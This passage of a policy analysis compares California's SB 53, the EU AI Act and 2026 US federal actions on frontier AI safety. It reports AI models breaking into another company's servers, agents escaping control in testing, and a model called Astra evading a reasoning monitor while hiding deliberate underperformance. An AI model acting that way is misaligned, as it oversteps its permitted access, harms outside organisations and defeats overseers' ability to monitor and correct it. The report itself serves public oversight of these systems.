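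The companies reply that one developer's restraint may achieve little. Google writes that its safeguards would protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Since attackers can choose the least protected model, Google could lose customers without preventing an attack. The Frontier Model Forum similarly argues that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

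This reply is convincing if the rival's model is just as capable and just as easy to get. If someone has already published the weights of an equally dangerous model, a strict filter on Google's model will stop very few determined attackers. The reply is much weaker when the rival's model is slightly less capable, because the missing ability may be the one the attacker needs. Some attackers will also give up after a refusal, or never discover which model has the weakest safeguards.

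To account for rivals without letting them set the whole standard, an AI developer could compare the risk of a release both with what rivals already offer and with a world without generative AI. The FDA similarly recommends two baselines for updated medical devices. Google already uses a world without generative AI as the baseline for its critical levels for misuse. If it also used that baseline to set a risk limit for releases, a careless competitor could not change the limit.

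## California's SB 53: disclosure as the basis for later rules

California was the first US state to require safety frameworks from AI developers by law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers still choose their own safeguards, but the largest ones must publish a framework, follow it, review it every year and justify any material change. Lawmakers hoped to learn enough from these disclosures to write better rules later.

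In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier AI bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, based SB 53 on that advice. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, SB 53 is narrower than SB 1047 and does not set particular standards for the companies' plans.

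### Duties, deadlines and penalties

SB 53 covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anyone who has trained or started to train one is a "frontier developer", but most of the law's duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten matters that a large developer's framework must explain. They include the developer's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. The developer must address each matter but can choose its own answer, so it could set a threshold very high and still comply.

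| Event | What a large developer must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Regular review | Review the framework and update it as appropriate | At least once a year |
| Material change to the framework | Publish the new version and a justification | Within 30 days |
| Release of a new frontier model | Publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Before or at release |
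| Internal use of frontier models | Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
| Critical safety incident | Report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tell an appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours of discovery |

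SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

A large developer that misses a deadline, makes a materially misleading statement about these risks or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share.

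### From a private decision to a public notice

Suppose a large developer promises in its framework that an outside firm will red-team its biology filter before every major release. On 1 March, management decides to use its own staff instead, and the change takes effect that day.

1. The company needs nobody's permission. No state official reviews the new wording in advance.
2. On 20 March it releases a new frontier model. The report it publishes that day must summarise how far outside evaluators took part, so an attentive reader may notice that none tested the filter.
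3. By 31 March it must publish the new framework and its justification.
4. Outsiders can then compare the two versions. The attorney general can sue if the company missed the deadline or misled the public.

The public may be reading a framework that the company replaced up to 30 days earlier. If the old version was still online on 20 March, the attorney general could argue that the company violated it. The company could reply that the new version already applied, and SB 53 does not settle who would be right.

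The law also does not define a "material" change or set any standard for the justification, so a developer's statement that its competitors do not pay for outside testing would count as one. By contrast, a medical device manufacturer that wants to lower the pass mark in its change control plan generally needs the FDA's agreement first.

The notice rule addresses the problem Zhu found, that developers often failed to mention material changes to their commitments. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, argued that companies could no longer abandon such commitments quietly. But a company can keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document that the rule doesn't cover. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. In February 2026, it dropped its promise to hold back dangerous models, which was in the voluntary policy.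 Anthropic explained that change at length anyway, but a less open company might not.

### Who counts as a whistleblower

Since the state relies on what companies report, it also needs to hear from employees who know that a report is wrong. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible colleagues about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern.

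SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments that narrowed eligibility this way. An engineer on a product team who found a dangerous result might not qualify.

Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law to report violations of SB 53. But SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety, so a company can create a serious danger without violating it. Only the narrower group has the new protection for warning about such a danger.

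### How the compute threshold ages

Lawmakers chose 10²⁶ operations to single out the most capable models, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many benchmarks on one scale so that they could compare models that had not taken the same tests. They estimated that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that needed 10²⁶ operations when Newsom signed the law needs, t years later,

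10²⁶ / 6ᵗ operations

| Date | Time since signing | Operations needed for the same ability |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025, law signed | 0 | 10²⁶ |
| September 2026 | 1 year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| January 2027, first state review due | 1¼ years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| September 2027 | 2 years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| January 2028, possible date for a new threshold | 2¼ years | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |

The last row assumes that a bill based on the first review would take as long as SB 53, which Wiener introduced in January 2025 and which took effect a year later. By then, training a model with that ability would take less than a fiftieth of the computing power in SB 53's threshold, and less than the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵.

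The problem already exists. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier.

SB 53 counts compute from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications along with the original training run. If a company uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations to pre-train a model and 4 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies. This rule has become more important. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, but that developers now rely much more on other methods.

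One of those methods is distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's answers. Suppose a company uses 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a large model, then 2 × 10²⁵ to train a small one on the large model's answers. The small model may acquire much of the large one's ability, but the law would probably not count the large model's training towards the small model's total, because the small model is not a modified version of the large one.

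If Kaplan's figures count training the same way SB 53 does, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were not frontier models under the law. Anthropic still needs a framework if it has trained, or started to train, even one model above the threshold. But SB 53 does not require it to publish risk assessments when it releases the smaller models or to report incidents involving them. Anthropic publishes assessments voluntarily, so for now the public still gets them but no longer has a legal guarantee that it will.

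Outsiders also have trouble working out which models SB 53 covers, because it does not require developers to publish their training compute. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) relied on outside analysts when it reported that only a few models exceeded the law's compute threshold, and it expected other major developers to cross it soon. Kaplan has since written that public estimates of Claude's training compute were typically too high.

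A fixed threshold can also become too broad. Epoch AI's projections of model counts suggest that as computing power grows, regulators will have to oversee many models above any given threshold or keep raising it. Raising it would exclude more efficient models, some of which California already misses, while lowering it would cover more unremarkable ones. A threshold based on tested capabilities would avoid this trade-off, but developers cannot test a model before training it.

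SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider whether companies can tell in advance if a definition covers them, and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold suits the first criterion, but it suits the second only if developers disclose how much compute they use. The department can only recommend changes, so the threshold stays the same unless the legislature acts.

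### The first year's frameworks and incident reports

Anthropic published its compliance framework before the law took effect. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, almost five months after the law took effect. Within four months of that publication, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking the law by not following the framework.

The framework commits OpenAI to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026), OpenAI assigned no tiers in its reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or Astra. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, counted this as at least three violations. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied and that the Preparedness Framework remained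 the foundation of its approach. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger the Hugging Face incident had just made prominent.

No court has ruled on the allegation. OpenAI might argue that it assigned the tiers without publishing them, but SB 53 also requires it to publish a summary of the framework's assessments and their results at release. If a court treated each release as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million. Still, the Midas Project could make such a specific accusation only because OpenAI had to put its promises in writing and is now legally bound to keep them.

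Incident reporting has a worse record. The state said that the Hugging Face incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, accesses or alters a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
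- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers, but nobody has reported a death, an injury or damage approaching $1 billion. The fourth category in SB 53's definition of an incident comes closest, but it requires both deception of the developer and a greater catastrophic risk. The Department of Technology does not have to cover this gap in the definition in its yearly review.

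The public cannot yet tell how many incidents developers have reported. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 1 January 2027.

### Enforcement through older laws

Attorney General Rob Bonta began investigating the incident in September and then served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and of misleading the public about it. Its caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but does not mention SB 53.

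*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Those remedies go well beyond SB 53, which only allows fines for breaking its disclosure rules. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

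### "Trust but verify" and the proposals to extend it

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study published on 10 November, gives the fullest defence of California's approach. It starts from the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and waiting too long. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then verify what the companies say. This gives lawmakers evidence for later rules without first having to decide which safeguards work.

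SB 53 does more for trust than for verification. Developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but the law does not require them to hire any or give the Office of Emergency Services power to inspect companies. Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step and want California to build up the organisations that can evaluate models. They also want the government to receive enough information about serious incidents and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They write that California must meanwhile decide which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. Some contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives those reports, so the study's support for the approach is not entirely impartial.

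The state has started to fill some of these gaps. In September, Newsom ordered agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He had recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

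The governor's office announced broader recommendations on 18 November, in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set minimum standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incidents and prove that they could shut down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could cap the use of AI to design its successors.

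These recommendations came 120 days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face incident, which is quick for a government, though they are not yet law. They only partly support the theory behind SB 53. Disclosure led to proposals for stricter rules, but companies made the most important disclosures outside the law's reporting system. Hugging Face and OpenAI announced the incident themselves, and Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. SB 53 apparently did not require the companies to tell anyone.

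### Whether disclosure is enough

Some critics think a law that lets companies choose their own safety levels changes little. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that a federal law should require companies to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, and should let agencies set and enforce standards, including minimum safety measures. ARI adds that SB 53 "lacks updateability", because the yearly review produces only recommendations. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and might act on those recommendations, but changes to a federal version of the law would have to wait for Congress.

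The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) replies that lawmakers should begin by requiring transparency, because AI develops too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. A detailed standard written in 2025 might have required tests that were obsolete by the time of the Hugging Face incident. This is a good reason not to fix every safeguard in law, but a weaker reason to have no minimum at all. Some precautions, such as monitoring a model while testing how well it can attack other computers, do not depend on settling difficult scientific questions.

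OpenAI now supports a similar requirement. It had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It proposed defining these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another company's security controls and compromise that company's confidential information. That definition would closely fit the Hugging Face incident but might not cover a model that sabotaged its own developer's research. According to Pho, Wiener thinks settling for the narrower law was a mistake.

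### The burden of state rules and the laws in New York and Illinois

The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* raises a different concern, that developers could face a dozen different sets of rules if many states write such laws. A bill in Michigan, for example, has no compute threshold and would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. A company could be covered in Michigan but exempt in California. The Reason Foundation suggests that states share one definition based on national and international standards, and thinks SB 53 might serve as a model despite its flaws.

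New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that, like California's, focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Singer and colleagues say SB 53 inspired both. Because the laws are similar, companies are less likely to face contradictory demands, but they may still have to file several reports on one incident and follow three sets of definitions as each state revises its own.

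SB 53 limits the burden in other ways. Its revenue threshold exempts smaller companies from most requirements, and it bars California's cities and counties from adding their own rules on catastrophic AI risk. The Office of Emergency Services can also let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead, if that rule is at least roughly as strict. Anthropic has said that much of its compliance framework reflects what it had done for years, which suggests that leading developers face only modest extra costs. Anthropic would prefer a single federal transparency standard, which would displace SB 53 if it overrode state law. Some in Washington have tried to override state law without imposing comparable duties.

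## The EU AI Act: a law with parts that can be updated

The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold without new legislation, unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects. California needs a new statute to change its threshold. The Act also leaves many details to guidelines, technical standards and a code of practice, so that officials and experts can revise them without amending the law. In the Act's first two years, however, the most important changes came through ordinary legislation.

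The Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models behind them. Systems for sensitive purposes, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan, count as high-risk and must meet detailed requirements. General-purpose models have lighter duties unless they pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. Its developer must assess and reduce the risk of severe harm. The Commission's AI Office supervises these models.

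### Who can change each layer

| Layer | Who can change it | Procedure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Act itself, including its list of banned practices | Parliament and Council | Ordinary legislation, proposed by the Commission | Over three years for the original Act, eight months for the 2026 amendment |
| The compute threshold and the list of high-risk uses | Commission | Delegated act, which Parliament or Council can block | Drafting, then usually three to six months |
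| Guidelines | Commission | Publication, usually after consultation | No fixed time |
| Harmonised standards | CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies | Experts draft them at the Commission's request | 41 months from request to the first standard |
| Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Independent experts and the AI Office | Rounds of drafting with companies, academics and campaign groups | About nine months for the first version |
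| A developer's own safety framework | The developer | Internal approval | The developer decides, but must review it yearly under the Code |

The lower layers have less legal force. Guidelines explain how the Commission reads the Act, but a court can read it differently. Standards and the Code are voluntary. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duty. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, notes that the Code does not carry this presumption, although the Commission presents it as a comparable tool. The Commission had not yet asked anyone to write standards for general-purpose models.

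### Amending the 10²⁵ threshold

The Act tells the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI* reproduces the rules for doing so. An amendment would go like this:

1. The Commission drafts the change and consults experts chosen by each member state. It usually also invites public comments for four weeks.
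2. It adopts the delegated act and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time.
3. Both have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, which is 361 of 720. The Council needs a qualified majority. Neither can rewrite the act.
4. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect. This can happen sooner if both tell the Commission that they will not object.

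Suppose the Commission adopts an act on 1 March 2027 that raises the threshold to 10²⁶. It could take effect around 1 June, or around 1 September if Parliament asks for more time. Training would meanwhile become more efficient. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, an ability that needed 10²⁶ operations in March would need this many in September:

10²⁶ / 6^0.5 ≈ 4 × 10²⁵

The new threshold would therefore be out of date by a factor of about 2.5 on its first day, not counting the time spent drafting it.

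This matters less than it would in California, because the EU threshold creates only a presumption. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model's capabilities do not pose a systemic risk. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines explain how to do so, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can therefore correct individual cases without a delegated act, but it can designate a small, dangerous model only if it knows about it.

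There has been pressure to change the threshold since at least July 2025. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on local companies. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states that September. By April 2026 it still had not committed to an update, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The consolidated Act of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10²⁵, the number negotiators chose in 2023.

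The Act sets no deadline for reviewing the threshold, so the Commission can put off the decision. US air-quality law, by contrast, requires a review every five years, and a court can enforce that deadline.

### The yearly review and a new ban

The Act requires a yearly review of its banned practices and high-risk uses. The Commission finished the first one on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. For its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the Commission consulted member states and the public and reviewed 3,791 incidents from an OECD database. Almost half of these fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, and about 30 percent needed a closer look. The data ended in May 2025, so even the newest incidents were nearly a year old when the report came out.

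The Commission proposed no change to the list of high-risk uses. Many member states thought it was too early to revise the list, because the rules for those uses did not yet apply and nobody had experience with them. The Commission did find a gap in the bans, which did not cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

Only legislation can change the list of bans, so the Commission could not close this gap by delegated act. The European Parliament and the Council were already negotiating a law to amend the Act, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and they used it to close the gap. The new ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about six months after the report.

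The ban is written so that the safeguards it requires can improve without another amendment. It applies to systems intended to make such images, and to systems that foreseeably and reproducibly make them and lack reasonable safeguards, such as filters or refusal training. According to the omnibus, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. Providers must also respond when users get round the safeguards. A filter that was adequate in 2026 might therefore no longer meet the legal standard in 2028, though its provider may not know exactly when that changed.

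### The Code's duties to update

The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but gives little detail on how. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides that detail. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed it that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act and find another way to show the AI Office that they do.

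Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a safety framework and then a report on each model that explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. Several duties are meant to keep these documents current. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, shows how one signatory turned those duties into internal procedures.

| Duty under the Code | What triggers it | OpenAI's procedure |
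|---|---|---|
| Review the framework | At least once every 12 months | Consider new capabilities, safeguards, incidents and laws; draw up a plan to fix any failure to follow the Code |
| Renew the report on a leading model | Every six months, with exceptions | Decide whether the report needs an update |
| Reassess a model's risk | Reasonable grounds to think the case for accepting the risk no longer holds | Carry out a new assessment, then update the report as appropriate |
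| Report a serious incident | The developer learns that its model was involved | Investigate, then check whether any law requires a report |

OpenAI gives three examples of changes or events that might require a new assessment: further training that materially changes a model's abilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase the risk, and a serious incident. For example, it might release a model on 1 January and connect it on 1 March to a tool that makes it much better at finding software flaws. If OpenAI recognises that this undermines its earlier conclusion, it has to reassess the model then. Otherwise, the next fixed check is on 1 July.

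That six-month check is a weak backstop because models change quickly. Astra had a successor within three months of its release. OpenAI also considers an update unnecessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe to one it has already assessed. Most updates will therefore depend on someone noticing a change. OpenAI says it "may" run lighter tests when it updates a model or suspects the risk has changed, but does not promise to do so every time.

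The Code sets deadlines for reporting incidents according to the harm. A developer must send the AI Office a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. The first three deadlines are shorter than California's general deadline of 15 days.

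A short reporting deadline does not help a company recognise an incident. OpenAI discovered its models' role in the Hugging Face intrusion only after the break-in, so even a report filed on time would have come too late to prevent it. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

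### Who approves a change at OpenAI

Senior OpenAI staff, including the heads of safety and security, can propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework. The company's lawyers oversee the process and decide which updates are required. Material changes then go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary responsible for complying with the Code. OpenAI must publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days, the same deadline as in California.

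The boards receive material updates "for oversight", but the framework does not require them to approve these updates. The Code asks each developer to define who oversees a risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides independent assurance. OpenAI's public document names the Irish board as the overseer for the EU but does not assign the other three roles by name. The full version that OpenAI gives the AI Office may assign them.

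Other companies may also have found this part of the Code hard to apply. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses on these four roles because they needed the most clarification, and offers a detailed checklist based on law and on practice in other safety-critical industries. Such a checklist can clarify what the Code expects without changing its text, though this one was published in October, 15 months after the Code.

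If OpenAI applies the framework's risk tiers, they could also prompt stronger safeguards. One sign that a model belongs in the middle tier for loss of control is that it can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. Astra usually evaded such a monitor when researchers told it to hide that it was underperforming. OpenAI should explain results like this when it assigns a tier, so the finding strengthens the Midas Project's complaint about the missing tiers. It does not prove that Astra belongs in the middle tier, which also depends on how well a model can do an expert's work.

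### The AI Office's first four months of enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

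| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 August | The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information |
| 1 September | The Commission confirmed that more than 30 providers had received requests |
| 11 September | A Commission spokesman said it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases |
| 14 October | Euronews reported requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models breaking into outside organisations |
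| 4 December | Bloomberg reported that formal cases against both companies could open that month or in January |

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the August requests covered developers' general duties and included extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers, had found the AI Office very cooperative until then. The Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) describes a second set of questions about copyright and training data.

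OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily given the AI Office some documents about the summer's incidents. The office judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. California's SB 53 gives the state no comparable power to demand answers.

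The Commission has talked about stronger measures but has not used them. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) calls a model recall the Act's sharpest tool and notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned one publicly in connection with specific incidents. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, describes the cases as the first real test of the rules for general-purpose models.

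Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that legal experts question how far the Commission's powers extend. The Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the EU market, but a research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the hacking. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that unreleased models may still fall under the Act. OpenAI's framework covers internal use only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around oversight. The companies could also argue that the Commission cannot fine them for what happened in July because its powers began later, although their duties already applied.

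### What the digital omnibus delayed

Companies were supposed to use harmonised standards to work out what the high-risk rules require in practice. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, while the rest were still in development.

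Parliament and the Council responded by moving the deadlines for complying with the high-risk rules.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as hiring or credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI built into regulated products, such as machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

According to the omnibus, the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities have made compliance more burdensome than expected. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would serve as their single contact point.

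The delay lowered protection for the people these systems assess, at least for now. A person wrongly rejected by a hiring program in early 2027 will not have the safeguards that the original Act would have provided by then. The omnibus also no longer requires companies to ensure that their staff understand AI, only to support training in it. And it lets the Commission limit some requirements for high-risk systems where other EU laws protect people equally well. This could remove duplicate paperwork, but its effect on safety depends on how strictly the Commission judges whether protection is equal.

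### Whether the flexible layers keep the law current

The rules for general-purpose models offer some support for the layered design. They had no harmonised standards either, but they took effect on time in August 2025 because companies could use the Code instead. The Code was ten weeks late but still came out before the duties began. Experts could write it much faster than the standards bodies could agree on standards, and each developer could then adapt its own framework. The drawbacks are that the Code gives companies that follow it weaker legal protection than standards would and leaves them more room to choose their own methods.

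Delegated acts have contributed much less. The omnibus took about eight months from the Commission's proposal to entry into force, not much longer than the six months Parliament and the Council can take to consider a delegated act after the Commission has drafted it. Lawmakers were hurrying to meet the high-risk deadline, so the next amendment may take longer. Still, the slow adoption of standards and the Commission's hesitation over the threshold delayed the Act more than the legislative procedure did.

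Delegation also raises a democratic objection, because setting the threshold is a political choice as well as a technical one. The threshold helps determine which companies must do the most demanding safety work, and France and Germany wanted to raise it partly to help their own industries. Parliament can reject the Commission's number but cannot substitute its own, and members who miss the vote make an objection harder to pass.

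Parliament and the Council keep real control over delegated acts. Either can revoke the Commission's power at any time, and the present delegation runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews unless one of them opposes it. They have no such control over the guidelines or the Code. The objection is therefore stronger against the Code, which companies helped to shape and which now guides their own supervision. However, the Code cannot add duties to the Act, and companies can comply in other ways.

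Frequent changes can also make the law hard to plan around. A developer may start training a model under one threshold and finish under another. The omnibus created a similar problem for high-risk systems when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than necessary, and those that had counted on a delay benefited.

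A fixed yearly review of the threshold would address part of this problem, especially with a transition period for models already in training. Developers would know when the number might change, and Parliament could ask the Commission to justify leaving it unchanged. The Commission would still need its power to designate individual models, because a dangerous one may appear between reviews.

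## The US government in 2026: emergency orders and voluntary testing

The US federal government intervened in the release of several leading AI models in 2026 without waiting for Congress to pass an AI law. It relied on an export-control statute, private requests and voluntary promises.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal basis | How quickly it moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump ordered agencies to set up voluntary testing of frontier models | An executive order, which binds agencies but not companies | Agencies had 60 days |
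| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export-control law | Three days after their release; lifted after 18 days |
| 26 June | OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group only | None; the White House asked | Full release 13 days later |
| 29 September | Six companies signed a safety accord | None; the companies volunteered | Deadlines agreed 65 days later |

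By comparison, SB 53 took effect about a year after it was introduced, and the EU needed eight months to amend its AI Act.

### The June order on voluntary testing

Trump signed the June order shortly after abruptly postponing a nearly identical draft, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), requires agencies to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

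Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and work with officials to choose those partners.

This is a secret capability threshold. Withholding a detailed list of hacking tests makes sense, since attackers could learn from it and developers could train their models to pass. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the government treats every company alike.

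Trump's order states that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing. That clause does not limit agencies' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to vetted cyber defenders. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

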